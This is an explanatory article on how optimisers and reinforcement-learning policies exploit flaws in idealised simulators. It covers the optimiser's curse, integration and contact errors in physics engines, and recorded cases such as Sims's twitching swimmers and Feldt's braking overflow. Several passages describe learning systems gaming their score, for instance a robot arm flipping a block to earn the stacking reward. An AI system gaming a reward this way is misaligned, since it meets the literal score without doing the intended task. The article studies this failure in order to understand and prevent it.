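# Idealised simulators and the solutions that work only inside them

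## What is an ideal-world assumption, and when does a solution exploit it?

A simulator is a program that predicts what a design or controller would do in the world and scores it. Engineers use simulators to compare wings, bridges and lenses before building them, and roboticists use them to train the software that moves a robot. No simulator reproduces the world in full. It may assume that roads are perfectly flat, that motors respond instantly, or that sensors have no noise. An ideal-world assumption is any such feature that is simpler or more favourable than the real setting. Many of these assumptions do little harm, but they become a problem when a program searches thousands or millions of candidates for the highest score, because the winner's score may depend on one of them. A simulator exploit is a solution whose high score depends on a way in which the simulator differs from reality.

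The searching program is the optimiser, a term that covers several methods. Evolutionary algorithms copy the best candidates with random changes and score the copies in turn. Gradient methods compute which small change would raise the score most, and make it. Reinforcement learning works by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward. In engineering design the candidate is a shape or a list of dimensions. In robotics it is usually a policy, the rule by which a controller turns what it senses into actions. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey of the field, define the score of a policy π as the reward it can expect to collect over time:

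J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Here sₜ is the state of the robot and its surroundings at step t, aₜ is the action, R is the reward, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Training in simulation raises J as the simulator computes it, but the robot's user cares about J in the real world.

People accept simulators as a substitute for the real world because they are cheaper, faster and safer. Work on real robots needs expensive hardware and a person in attendance, and it is hard to automate. A modern simulator runs thousands of robots at once, faster than real time, can repeat an experiment exactly, and damages no hardware when a robot crashes. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, reports that the developers of GR00T N1, a model for humanoid robots, produced 780,000 simulated trajectories in 11 hours, the equivalent of about 6,500 hours of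 human demonstration. Speed also matters in evolutionary search, where simulation makes it feasible to run more generations than physical trials would allow, as Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) note in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of first-hand anecdotes from researchers.

According to *Physical AI*, real legged robots now routinely walk using policies trained only in simulation. So a simulator can be wrong in many ways and still be useful, and a list of its errors is not enough to tell which results to distrust.

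### Four kinds of departure from reality

*Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) identifies the simplification of complex phenomena as a major reason simulations differ from reality. Simplification can mean several things, which need different fixes.

A simulator can leave a feature out altogether. Aljalbout and colleagues report that few robot simulators model the battery. However, the torque a motor can deliver scales with the battery's voltage, which drops under heavy load. A policy trained in a simulator without a battery model may command more torque than the real robot can deliver, and it will tend to do so in the fastest movements, where the shortfall matters most.

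A simulator can also include a feature but simplify its physics. In most simulators, motors deliver torque instantly and in proportion to the command. Real motors lag, don't respond to very small commands, and drive gears with some play in them. Many simulators also simplify contact by letting solid objects touch at single points. Real surfaces deform, stick and slip, so a grasp that holds in the simulator may slip in a real robot hand.

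Simulators also produce numerical error, even when the physical law they use is right. A simulator updates its physics at intervals of simulated time called time steps, and longer steps make it faster but less accurate. Some motions benefit from the inaccuracy, as when Karl Sims's simulated swimmers gained energy from integration errors.

The remaining kind of ideal-world assumption is a missing limit on what people can build. A simulator can get the physics and arithmetic right and still allow an object that nobody could build. For example, one evolutionary search designed an optical system with a lens more than 20 metres thick.

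A simulator can also be wrong because a correct equation contains a wrong value, such as a friction coefficient set too high, and this is often easier to deal with. *Physical AI* separates parameter errors, which calibration against measurements can fix, from structural errors, which it cannot. For example, no choice of values can fix a model that omits the twisting of a cable. The categories overlap, since a flat road is a structural error if the simulator has no road profile but a parameter error if it has a profile with the height set to zero.

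### A car on a flat road

The following car is an invented example and not a recorded case. Suppose that an optimiser designs a car in a simulator whose only road is perfectly flat. The score penalises discomfort, measured as the peak vertical acceleration a of the car's body in m/s², and it charges 0.02 points for every kilogram m of suspension:

J = −a − 0.02 m

Suppose a suspension weighs 60 kg. On the flat road nothing pushes the body up or down, so a is zero for every car, whether its suspension is soft, stiff, broken or absent. The score then depends only on the penalty for mass. The car with a suspension scores −1.2 and the car without one scores 0, so the optimiser deletes the suspension, which is the correct answer under this score.

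Now give the road a gentle wave with an amplitude Y of 1 cm and a length L of 5 m, and drive over it at a speed V of 20 m/s (72 km/h). *Ground Vehicle Dynamic Analysis for Ride Quality* (2021) gives the conversion from the shape of such a road to the motion under the wheels:

y(t) = Y sin(2πVt/L), with frequency f = V/L = 20/5 = 4 Hz

A car without a suspension follows the road exactly, if one ignores the give in its tyres. Differentiating y(t) twice yields the peak acceleration of the body:

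a = (2πf)² Y = (25.1)² × 0.01 ≈ 6.3 m/s²

That acceleration is almost two-thirds of gravity, and it recurs four times a second on a wave that a driver might not see. With an amplitude of 1.6 cm, the wheels would leave the ground at every crest because the road would drop away faster than gravity could pull the car down.

A suspension puts a spring and a damper between the wheel and the body. Two numbers describe it. The natural frequency fₙ is the rate at which the body bobs on its springs after a push, and the damping ratio ζ is the strength of the damper as a fraction of what would stop the bobbing without any overshoot. With r = f/fₙ, the amplitude X of the body's motion follows from a standard formula, which *Lecture 2 4 Base excitation*, from a university course on vibrations, derives:

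X/Y = √[ (1 + (2ζr)²) / ((1 − r²)² + (2ζr)²) ]

Car makers have long aimed for a natural frequency of about 1 Hz, and *Magic Numbers in Design of Suspensions for Passenger Cars* (1991) lists 1 as the "magic number" for the bounce of the body. If fₙ = 1 Hz and ζ = 0.3, then r = 4 and 2ζr = 2.4, which gives X/Y = √(6.76/230.76) ≈ 0.17. The body moves by 1.7 mm, and its peak acceleration falls to about 1.1 m/s². The score is now −6.3 without the suspension and −2.3 with it, so the ranking has reversed, although the score formula, the cars and the laws of motion have not changed.

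One wave at one speed is still an ideal-world assumption, and an optimiser could exploit it by removing the damper. By the same formula, this lowers the acceleration at 20 m/s further, to 0.4 m/s². But at 5 m/s the same wave arrives at 1 Hz, the natural frequency, and the undamped body bounces higher with every wave until the springs hit their stops.

| Car | Flat road | Wave at 20 m/s | Wave at 5 m/s |
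|---|---|---|---|
| No suspension | 0 | 6.3 | 0.4 |
| 1 Hz suspension, ζ = 0.3 | 0 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| 1 Hz suspension, no damper | 0 | 0.4 | grows without limit |

*Peak vertical acceleration of the body, in m/s².*

Softer springs also lower the acceleration. At a natural frequency of 0.25 Hz, with ζ still at 0.3, it drops to about 0.24 m/s² at 20 m/s. But a soft spring also sags under the car's weight, by g/(2πfₙ)², where g is the acceleration of gravity. The Contact Patch, an online text on vehicles, puts the sag at around 250 mm for 1 Hz, and at 0.25 Hz it comes to 4 metres. A simulator without a limit on spring travel would allow this design. Adding the road therefore removes one exploit but leaves others possible. To design a usable suspension, engineers need measured road profiles, a range of speeds and the space available under the car.

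Stress-testing the winner inside the simulator would not have helped. On the flat road, the car without a suspension keeps its perfect ride at any speed and under any load, so it looks extremely robust. The survey *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) makes the general point that robustness is stability under changes and does not show that a result matches reality.

### Exploits and ordinary losses

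Nearly every solution does somewhat worse outside the simulator than inside it. The usual name for the difference between how a solution behaves in simulation and how it behaves in the world is the reality gap, though usage varies. Aljalbout and colleagues reserve that name for the difference between the two environments, and give the difference in scores a name of its own, the performance gap:

G(π) = | J_sim(π) − J_real(π) |

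A large G is a warning, but it cannot tell an exploit from an ordinary loss. It describes one policy at a time and hides the direction of the error. What matters for an exploit is how the error differs between candidates. Write the simulated score of a candidate x as

J_sim(x) = J_real(x) + e(x)

where e(x) is the simulator's error in favour of x. If e is much the same for all candidates, they all disappoint by a similar amount and the best one in the simulator is still the best one outside. That is an ordinary loss on transfer. In an exploit, the winner's lead comes from e. Taking the wave at 20 m/s as the real road, the flat-road simulator errs by 6.3 points in favour of the car without a suspension and by only 1.1 in favour of the other. Both cars ride worse than predicted, but only one of them won because of the error. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) has a compact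 phrase for this: reinforcement learning finds the region where the simulator is "wrong in the policy's favour".

A simulator that leaves out the battery can produce solutions that exploit the omission and solutions that don't. Of two walking policies trained in it, one might keep some torque in reserve and walk only a little slower on the real robot as the voltage sags. The other might come top in simulation because of a long leap that takes the full torque of every motor, then fall on the real robot. A practical test is to correct the suspect feature in the simulator and score the winner and the runners-up again. If the lead disappears, it depended on that feature. Some solutions owe a third or a half of their lead to the error, and for these, exploitation is a matter of degree.

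*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) treats "reality gap" and "simulator exploitation" as names for one phenomenon, and holds that a reinforcement learning algorithm will inevitably discover and exploit even the tiniest inaccuracies. Some legged robots trained in simulation walk in the real world without further training, which is evidence against "inevitably". Treating the two terms as synonyms is also unhelpful, because a policy can fail on a slippery floor even if no search favoured slippery floors.

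### Simulator faults and objective faults

A solution can also disappoint when the simulator is right but the score measures the wrong thing. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm whose task was to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm earned it by flipping the block over. A real arm could earn the same reward by flipping a real block. Similarly, when Sims scored his creatures on average ground speed over ten simulated seconds, they evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over, as real towers would.

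One way to check a suspicious top-scoring solution is to ask whether it would earn the same score in the real world under the same scoring rule. If it would not, the simulator is at fault, but if it would and the result is still useless, the problem is the objective. A surprising solution is not enough to show a fault in either, since it may be a good one.

Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. The term covers both faults, because they count the choice of training environment, as well as the reward, as part of a task's specification. In one of their examples, a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They treat the simulator bug as incidental and the underlying fault as a failure of abstraction, which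 can also occur outside simulators. The designer worked from a simplified picture of the world that was wrong at a point the search could reach. Similarly, the designer of a system that optimises traffic might assume that the routing infrastructure has no software bugs or security holes, and a sufficiently clever agent could find one. Designers seldom state such assumptions. More often the detail never occurred to them, and more complex tasks have more such details.

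The flat-road car supports this argument, since its simulator contains no bug and the code works exactly as documented. The traffic parallel is looser because it captures the designer's mistake but not the consequences. A security hole in the routing system exists in the world, so a solution that uses it keeps working after deployment and causes harm by succeeding. When a loophole exists only in a simulator, a solution that relies on it stops working outside the simulator, and the harm comes from that failure. A trial on real hardware will usually reveal reliance on a simulator loophole but may well miss the use of a real security hole.

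The two faults are sometimes hard to tell apart, because the simulator and the score can be the same piece of code. Lehman and colleagues describe how William Punch worked with physicists on an evolutionary search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The physicists' model of the forces between atoms supplied the score, and the search put all the atoms at one point. When the physicists asked why the algorithm had broken the laws of physics, Punch's team asked why the model had not covered this case. After a patch, the search found another very low-energy arrangement that broke a different law, and the physicists ended the collaboration. Real carbon would not have had the energy that the model computed, so by the question above the simulator was at fault. Lehman and colleagues nevertheless classify the story, like that of the thick lens, under misspecified fitness functions, which they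 keep separate from bugs.

*Physical AI* may err in the other direction. Its account of the reality gap includes a success check that accepts a part pushed to the right depth, even though the part would not hold in a real fixture. A depth gauge on a real bench would accept the part too, so by the same question this is a fault in the objective.

For some of these cases the label hardly matters, because changing either the score or the simulator fixes the problem. An optical designer can rule out an absurdly thick lens by capping thickness in the score or by adding a model of manufacture to the simulator. But the car's simulator needs a road with bumps. If a rule only required every car to have a suspension, the optimiser would fit the lightest one allowed, with springs of arbitrary stiffness, because every stiffness scores the same on a flat road.

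## Why do optimisers find the places where a simulator is wrong?

An optimiser selects candidates only by their simulated scores. A candidate can score highly because it is good or because the simulator overrates it, and picking the highest score favours both. The simulated score can be written as J_sim(x) = J_real(x) + e(x), where J_real(x) is the real score and e(x) is the amount by which the simulator overrates x.

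Let x* be the candidate with the best simulated score and x° the candidate that is best in reality. By definition,

J_sim(x*) ≥ J_sim(x°)

J_real(x*) ≤ J_real(x°)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

e(x*) ≥ e(x°)

So the simulator overrates the winner at least as much as it overrates the best real candidate. This holds for every simulator and every pattern of error, and it needs no probability theory. The first line also limits the damage:

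J_real(x°) − J_real(x*) ≤ e(x*) − e(x°)

When an optimiser picks the candidate with the highest simulated score, the loss in real performance cannot exceed the difference between the simulator's error on that candidate and its error on the candidate that is best in reality. An error that is the same for every candidate therefore causes no loss.

When a simulator underrates a good design, the optimiser moves on to others and nobody builds that design. The engineers miss an opportunity, but they get no unpleasant surprise. When the simulator overrates a design, the optimiser keeps refining it. So even if a simulator underrates designs as often as it overrates them, the winning designs will still tend to be overrated.

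### The optimiser's curse

Suppose now that the errors are random and average zero, so that the simulator is right on average about each candidate. In any one draw of the errors, the highest score is at least as high as the score of any candidate named in advance. The same must be true of the averages:

E[ maxᵢ J_sim(i) ] ≥ maxᵢ E[ J_sim(i) ]

The left side is the winner's average score, and the right side is the best candidate's real score. No winner can have a higher real score than the best candidate, so the winner's score overstates its real score on average, unless the best candidate wins every time.

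*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name. The paper is about decision analysis, in which an analyst estimates the value of several projects and recommends the one with the highest estimate. A manager who always follows this advice should expect the chosen projects to fall short of their estimates on average, even if every estimate is unbiased.

The size of the effect depends on the number of candidates. Take N equally good designs with a real score of 0 and independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. If Φ(v) is the probability that one error is below v, the probability that all N are below v is Φ(v)ᴺ. With ten designs, the winner's error is negative only if all ten errors are, which happens once in 1,024 searches. The average error of the winner follows from the same formula:

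| Designs compared | Winner's average overstatement |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 |

*In standard deviations of the simulator's error.*

The values for up to ten designs match those of Smith and Winkler, whose examples Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. The values grow slowly after that, and going from a thousand designs to a million adds only about 1.6.

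The overstatement is largest when the designs are equally good, because then only error separates them. Smith and Winkler also tried three alternatives whose real values lay a distance Δ apart. At Δ = 1, the best alternative is chosen 73% of the time, and the average overstatement falls to 0.54, from 0.85 for equal alternatives. At Δ = 3, the best is chosen 98% of the time and the overstatement is 0.07. The original article printed these two overstatements as 0.22 and 0.00, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected after finding an error in their simulation model.

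Shared errors also weaken the curse. In another example from Ben-Haim's notes, two alternatives are equally good, and each one's estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the winner's estimate is too high on average. If the errors always agree, both estimates are too high 50% of the time, and the winner's estimate is correct on average. Designs scored in one simulator share its physics, so their errors partly agree, and the table above probably exaggerates the effect for similar designs.

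### Simulation optimisation bias

Robotics has its own version of the inequality. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, consider a policy with adjustable numbers θ and a simulator with uncertain physical parameters ξ, such as masses, friction and delays. They train the policy on n random settings of these parameters, a technique called domain randomisation, and maximise its average score:

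Ĵₙ(θ) = (1/n) Σ J(θ, ξᵢ)

The simulation optimisation bias is the amount by which the best average on the sampled settings exceeds, in expectation, the best average that any policy could achieve over all settings:

b = E[ max_θ Ĵₙ(θ) ] − max_θ E[ J(θ, ξ) ] ≥ 0

They illustrate the bias with a person in a catapult who may be on Mars or Venus and has to set the spring to fly as low as possible. In a simplified version, the height is (θ − x)², where θ is the spring setting, x is 0 on Mars and 1 on Venus, and each planet is equally likely. The best compromise is θ = 0.5, which gives an average height of 0.25. An optimiser that has sampled only one planet sets θ to suit that planet and predicts a height of zero. The bias is the gap between this prediction and the best average height, which is 0.25 here. With n samples, the bias is 1/(4n) on average, or 0.025 for ten samples.

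In a real problem nobody can compute b, because it requires an average over every possible setting. Muratore and colleagues therefore estimate a related quantity, the optimality gap G(θᶜ), which is how far a candidate policy θᶜ falls short of the best policy over all settings. Their estimator compares the candidate with the best policy for a finite sample:

Ĝₙ(θᶜ) = max_θ Ĵₙ(θ) − Ĵₙ(θᶜ)

If the candidate did not train on the sample, this estimate is too large by exactly b on average, so it is an upper bound in expectation. The estimate also shrinks on average as n grows, because a single policy that has to suit more settings has less room to fit the quirks of any one. Muratore and colleagues stop training when it is small enough.

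This guarantee covers only worlds that the simulator could have sampled. If the catapult stands on a third planet with x = 3, more samples of Mars and Venus will drive the bias towards zero, but the prediction will still be badly wrong. The optimiser settles on θ = 0.5 and predicts an average height of 0.25, but the person flies to 6.25.

### When the errors point the same way

The third planet is an example of systematic error, which follows a pattern across candidates. Random error is easier to handle, especially if it changes from run to run. In *On Training in Imagination*, Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) study REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm that uses simulated runs to estimate which change to a policy would raise its reward. They show that noise with an average of zero leaves this estimate unbiased and adds at most some variance, which falls as the number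 of runs grows. But if a simulator omits something that would lower the reward, every run omits it, so more runs do not reduce the error.

A missing cost also creates a direction in which candidates seem to improve. Suppose that a robot earns a reward equal to its speed v, but that faster walking causes slipping and wear with a cost of v²/2, which the simulator leaves out:

J_real(v) = v − v²/2

J_sim(v) = v

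e(v) = v²/2

Engineers compare the simulator with a real robot at speeds up to 0.2 and find an error of at most 0.02. These speeds are the validated region, the range of states and actions over which someone has checked the simulator against measurements. The optimiser moves beyond this region because every increase in speed raises the simulated score. The real score also rises until v = 1, but then it falls, reaching zero at v = 2, where the simulated score is twice what it was at v = 1. Because the simulated score rises at the same rate throughout, it gives no indication of where the real score starts to fall.

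The same happens with many adjustable numbers. The slope ∇J_sim that a gradient method follows has two parts:

∇J_sim = ∇J_real + ∇e

The slope of the simulator's score is the slope of the real score plus the slope of the error. At a smooth peak of the real score, the real slope is zero, so any slope in the simulator's score comes from the error. A search that follows this slope will leave the best real solution for solutions that the simulator overrates more. Even a small error can move the optimum a long way if it changes steeply between neighbouring candidates.

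This may explain a pattern that roboticists suspected early on. Koos and colleagues suggested in 2010 that the fittest solutions in simulation often rely on poorly simulated phenomena, according to *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* by Muratore, Ramos and colleagues. In a recent example from *Prism-GRPO* (2026), a robot had to place a can next to a pot. A strong simulated collision could push the pot unrealistically far, so some policies shoved the pot and still passed the simulator's success check. On real hardware, the same impact moved the pot much less, and such attempts often failed.

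### Low average error and stronger search

Engineers often judge a simulator by its average error on a sample of ordinary cases, which can be a poor guide to its error on the winner of a long search. Suppose the candidates' real scores vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the simulator adds independent random errors of the same size. On average, half of the winner's simulated score is then error.

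Now suppose the simulator omits a cost, and one candidate in 1,000 exploits the omission, scoring 20 in the simulator and −5 in reality. This adds only 0.025 to the average error across all candidates. A test on 100 random candidates would include none of these cases nine times out of ten.

| Candidates searched | Random error only: simulated | Random error only: real | With the flaw: simulated | With the flaw: real |
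|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 5.1 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 14.3 | −2.3 |

*Average score of the winner.*

With random error alone, the winner always performs worse in reality than its simulated score, but more search still produces a better real design. With the flaw, more search improves the real result slightly at first and then makes it much worse, because a search of 1,000 candidates has a 63% chance of including the exploit, which outscores every other candidate in the simulator. The optimiser's curse alone is therefore a reason to discount the winner's score, while systematic error can be a reason to search less.

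*CriticHack* (2026) describes a similar switch in a related setting, where the errors are in a learned model that scores a robot's behaviour from images. Under weak optimisation, a type of behaviour becomes more common if its average reward is higher than that of the behaviour it competes with. Under strong optimisation, whether it becomes more common depends on how much of the very top of the reward range it occupies. In one case, attempts on the wrong object received the highest scores, so strong optimisation made them more frequent and task success fell.

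*Observing the Effects of Overdesign in the Automatic Design of Control Software* (Birattari, Delhaisse and colleagues, 2016) reports the clearest measurement of such a reversal with real robots. The team evolved neural networks to control a swarm of 20 small wheeled robots, which had to gather on either of two black circles. The score was the share of the swarm on the fuller circle after 240 seconds. Each generation contained 100 networks, each tested ten times in simulation. The team repeated the evolution 30 times, saved the best network after 4, 16, 64 and 256 generations, and then tested every saved network once in simulation and once on the real swarm.

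Between generation 64 (about 64,000 simulated trials) and generation 256 (about 256,000), the average score rose in simulation and fell in reality. Both changes were statistically significant. Birattari and colleagues call this overdesign and compare it to overfitting, in which a model learns the peculiarities of its training examples and does worse on new ones. More training examples usually reduce overfitting, but more trials in the same faulty simulator would not add the physics it lacks. The researchers describe their results as preliminary because they tested one design method on one task.

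### Recent measurements on real robots

Two experiments from 2026 address this question with far larger policies. In *WEVO*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot to carry bottles and a basket, guided by camera images and a written instruction. After learning from simulated demonstrations, the policy succeeded in 40%, 20% and 10% of real trials on three tasks. The success rates fell to 30%, 0% and 0% after reinforcement learning in the same simulator, which reproduced the room almost photographically.

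With 20 trials per task and one training run, chance could explain any one of these drops. Across the tasks, successes fell from 14 to 6 out of 60 trials, which is suggestive. Chen and colleagues call the result "consistent with" the policy exploiting the remaining visual differences between simulator and reality. To establish this, one would also want to see the policy's simulated score rise as its real success fell, and to find which visual difference it relied on.

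More optimisation did help in a different simulator. Chen and colleagues used a learned simulator, a neural network that predicts what the robot's camera will see, and adjusted it with 20 real recordings per task. After they ran the same algorithm in it for 15 rounds, average real success had risen from 23.3% to 75.0%, and simulated success had risen too. When they scored these improving policies in the original simulator, success stayed nearly level on two tasks and fell on the third. The original simulator was thus good enough for training a first policy but not for identifying which later policies were better.

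In *Rollback*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked a robot policy's real-world success over eight hours of training in a learned simulator. They argue that an improving policy drifts towards the states that the simulator's training data covers least. For example, if the simulator wrongly predicts that a block will stay upright when it should topple, a search can exploit that error and count the attempt as a success. They therefore kept correcting the simulator with new recordings from the robot. In a ball-tossing task, success rose from 25.6% to 40.0%. With the simulator frozen in its initial state, success reached only 26.7%, one more successful throw in 90 than at the start.

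The frozen simulator brought almost no benefit, but it did not make the robot worse. In a second task, pulling blocks from a tower, the policy trained with a frozen simulator succeeded 64.7% of the time, compared with 69.3% with corrections and 58.7% for the best competing method. Training also used real recordings directly, which may have limited the harm from simulator errors. Neither experiment repeats the design of Birattari and colleagues, with many independent runs in one fixed simulator and real-world tests at several stages, so there is little evidence of a reversal in modern systems.

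### When exploitation should not be expected

Muratore and colleagues write in their 2019 paper that any optimisation method will automatically exploit a simulator's imperfections. The argument above supports the weaker claim that this happens only if an exploit exists, it raises the score more than genuine improvement would, and the search reaches it.

A weak search often misses the exploit. In the invented example, a search of ten candidates has a 1% chance of including it. An engineer who makes small changes to a proven design and stops after a few rounds is also likely to miss it. But for gradient methods, the number of candidates is a poor guide to the chance of finding the exploit, because a few hundred steps in a consistent direction can go further than a million random guesses.

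Exploitation is also unlikely when the errors vary much less between candidates than the real scores do. Short predictions help because errors have less time to build up. *Dream-MPC* (2026) describes a controller that plans a short way ahead in a learned model and replans at every step. In 30 test episodes of swinging up a two-link pendulum, the controller's predicted returns stayed close to its actual returns, which were measured on a simulated pendulum. *Dream-MPC* attributes the close match to the short planning horizon and constant replanning.

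Success in simulation and on real robots can also rise together. *From Digital to Physical* (2026) reports that an automated system for developing robot policies raised average success on four tasks from 0.53 to 0.64 in simulation and from 0.51 to 0.68 on real robots. The paper takes this as a sign that the system did more than exploit the simulator. But the policies also trained on real data, and those in one of the two laboratories trained only on real data. This could account for much of the improvement on real robots.

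Finally, some exploits are hard to find even with a long search. If an exploit requires a precise sequence of movements, there may be no partial version that earns a higher score, in which case a method that accepts only small improvements will not find it. A later search in the same simulator may still find it by using a larger population or bigger random changes. In contrast, an optimiser can reach the flat-road car's exploit in small steps, because every kilogram it removes from the suspension raises the score a little.

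## How do numerical errors in a physics engine become useful to a simulated body?

A physics engine is the part of a simulator that computes how bodies move and collide. Most scores for a moving body reward speed, distance or height, and all of these take energy. In the real world the energy has to come from a motor, a muscle or a fall. In a physics engine, numerical errors can also add energy, and a body that moves in a way that triggers them can go faster or higher than its motors alone could take it.

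### Energy from the time step

An engine computes motion in time steps of length h. The simplest method, explicit Euler, treats velocity and force as constant during each step. Take a limb that swings about a joint as if on a spring, with an angular frequency of ω radians per second. If x is its displacement and v its velocity, one step gives

xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + h vₙ

vₙ₊₁ = vₙ − h ω² xₙ

The energy of the swing, per kilogram, is E = ½(v² + ω²x²). Inserting the new values gives

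Eₙ₊₁ = [1 + (ωh)²] Eₙ

Without friction, a real swing would keep its energy, but a simulated one gains some at every time step, and the gain rises with the square of the swing's frequency.

| | Slow swing, ω = 2 rad/s | Fast twitch, ω = 50 rad/s |
|---|---|---|
| After 1 step | 1.0004 | 1.25 |
| After 10 steps | 1.004 | 9.3 |
| After 100 steps (1 s) | 1.04 | about 5 billion |

*Energy as a multiple of its starting value, for a time step of 0.01 s.*

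Friction and drag take energy out again. With a damping ratio ζ, the square of the swing's amplitude changes at each step by the factor

1 − 2ζωh + (ωh)²

The swing therefore grows only if ωh exceeds 2ζ. If ζ is 0.05, the slow swing correctly dies away, while the fast twitch still grows by 20% per step. An engineer who tests such an engine on ordinary walking or paddling will see nothing wrong.

Halving the time step reduces the twitch's growth over a tenth of a second from a factor of 9.3 to 3.4, but doubles the computing time. Updating the velocity first and then moving the body with the new velocity is a remedy that takes less computing. The quantity v² + ω²x² − hω²xv then stays exactly constant, so the energy of an undamped swing fluctuates but does not keep growing, as long as ωh is below 2.

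### Energy from contact

Collisions are harder to compute because the force jumps from zero to a large value at a moment that usually falls between two time steps. One common shortcut is to let bodies overlap slightly and then push them apart with a stiff spring.

Suppose that a 1 kg body reaches the floor at 1 m/s, and that the time step is again 0.01 s. If the body is just above the floor at one update, it feels no contact force during the next step and ends up 1 cm below the surface, still moving at 1 m/s. With a contact spring of 20,000 N/m, the overlap d now stores

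½kd² = ½ × 20,000 × 0.01² = 1 J

The body arrived with 0.5 J of kinetic energy and still has it, in addition to the energy now stored in the contact spring. A real spring of this stiffness would have stopped the body at a depth of 7 mm. The ratio of stored energy to kinetic energy is kh²/m = (ωh)², where h is the time step and ω = √(k/m) is the angular frequency at which the body would bounce on the spring. Doubling the time step therefore quadruples the energy the body gains from the error.

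The speed at which the body leaves the floor depends on the integration method. If the engine computed the rest of the bounce exactly, the body would leave with all 1.5 J, at 1.7 m/s. Explicit Euler adds its own errors, and three steps later the body leaves at 7 m/s with 24.5 J, 49 times the energy it brought. Updating the velocity before the position happens to give the correct 1 m/s here, but with a spring of 30,000 N/m the body leaves at 2 m/s, with four times the energy it brought. This method fixed the error in the swinging limb, but it can still fail when a force switches on between steps.

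An overlap of 1 cm is the worst case. The surplus energy in the first spring averages 0.33 J over all the heights at which the body might be at the last update before contact. But a search can select movements whose timing produces deep overlaps. Engines usually add damping to the contact to absorb the surplus, but if the damping is too weak, the body keeps some of it.

### Sims's swimmers and jumpers

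In the early 1990s Karl Sims evolved the shapes and controllers of virtual creatures made of connected blocks. He rewarded creatures in water for swimming speed. According to Lehman and colleagues, his simulator at first used a simple Euler method, which worked well for typical motion. Some creatures then evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, and the accumulated integration errors drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. The formula above fits this account, since a small, light part can swing at a much higher frequency than a whole body.

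Lehman and colleagues do not describe the patch, but it was probably a switch to Runge-Kutta-Fehlberg, the more accurate method used in the simulator that Sims published in 1994. This method estimates its error and adjusts the time step.

When Sims rewarded jumping height, the search found a fault in the code that detected and resolved collisions. If a creature knocked the corners of two of its body parts together in a certain way, an error threw it into the air. Sims patched this as well. The fault was a programming mistake, so a shorter time step might not have removed it. The twitching swimmers had instead relied on the known inaccuracy of a method that worked as designed.

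*Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers* describes how Taylor and Massey rebuilt Sims's system in 1999 and early 2000 on MathEngine, a commercial physics engine, with a time step of 0.05 s. Some creatures evolved movements too violent for the engine to resolve at that step, and errors built up until the body parts appeared to blow apart in random directions. Taylor and Massey counted the engine's warnings for each creature and stopped the test if there were too many, or if a part moved implausibly fast. These checks catch creatures that explode but can miss one that gains a little energy at each step and stays in one piece. Taylor and Massey found weaknesses in every engine they tried and thought that an evolutionary search would almost inevitably run into them.

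### Soft robots that lengthened the time step

Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved the bodies of soft robots, built from small cells, to move across the ground. To save computing time, their simulator set its time step by the number of cells, using shorter steps for bodies with more cells, which it treated as less stable. Lehman and colleagues report that the search shrank the robots to only a few cells, which gave them a long time step. The lowest cells could then sink into the ground between two updates before the engine detected the collision and pushed them upward. This error gave the robots extra energy, which made them vibrate and drift quickly over the ground.

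Unlike the bodies of Sims's swimmers, this robot's body determined how accurately the simulator simulated it. The surplus energy from a contact grows with the square of the time step, so a robot that doubled its step could gain up to four times as much per impact. A search could therefore shed cells gradually and earn a higher reward along the way.

Cheney's team increased the simulator's damping at ground contact, raised the minimum robot size, and adjusted the time-step calculation to reduce sinking. The new minimum size ruled out the particular robots that the search had found, while the other two changes reduced the error itself.

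### An overflow in a braking system

In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved programs to control a system that stops landing aircraft with a cable, a case that involves neither integration nor overlap. In *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming*, Feldt (1998) explains that every 10 metres the program sets the brake pressure on two drums attached to the cable. The score adds up penalties, so a perfect program would score zero. A program is penalised for stopping too far from the target distance, loading the cable beyond 360 kN, slowing the pilot at more than 2.8 g, and exceeding the strength of the aircraft.

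Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but it produced nearly perfect programs almost at once, even for heavy bombers. According to Lehman and colleagues, he found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm and began to suspect the simulator. The programs were creating a force so large that the number no longer fitted in the computer's memory and rolled over, sometimes to zero. When that happened, the simulator calculated no stress on the cable, the aircraft or the pilot, and gave extremely violent braking a perfect score.

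A 16-bit counter, for example, can count up to 65,535, and adding one more returns it to zero. Lehman and colleagues call the fault a floating-point overflow, but standard floating-point arithmetic returns infinity when a number grows too large. Rolling over is typical of integers, so the exact mechanism is unclear. Lehman and colleagues also do not say how Feldt repaired the fault. In his 1998 results, the best of 80 evolved programs failed 392 of 10,000 test landings and the worst failed 3,609, which suggests the loophole was gone by then.

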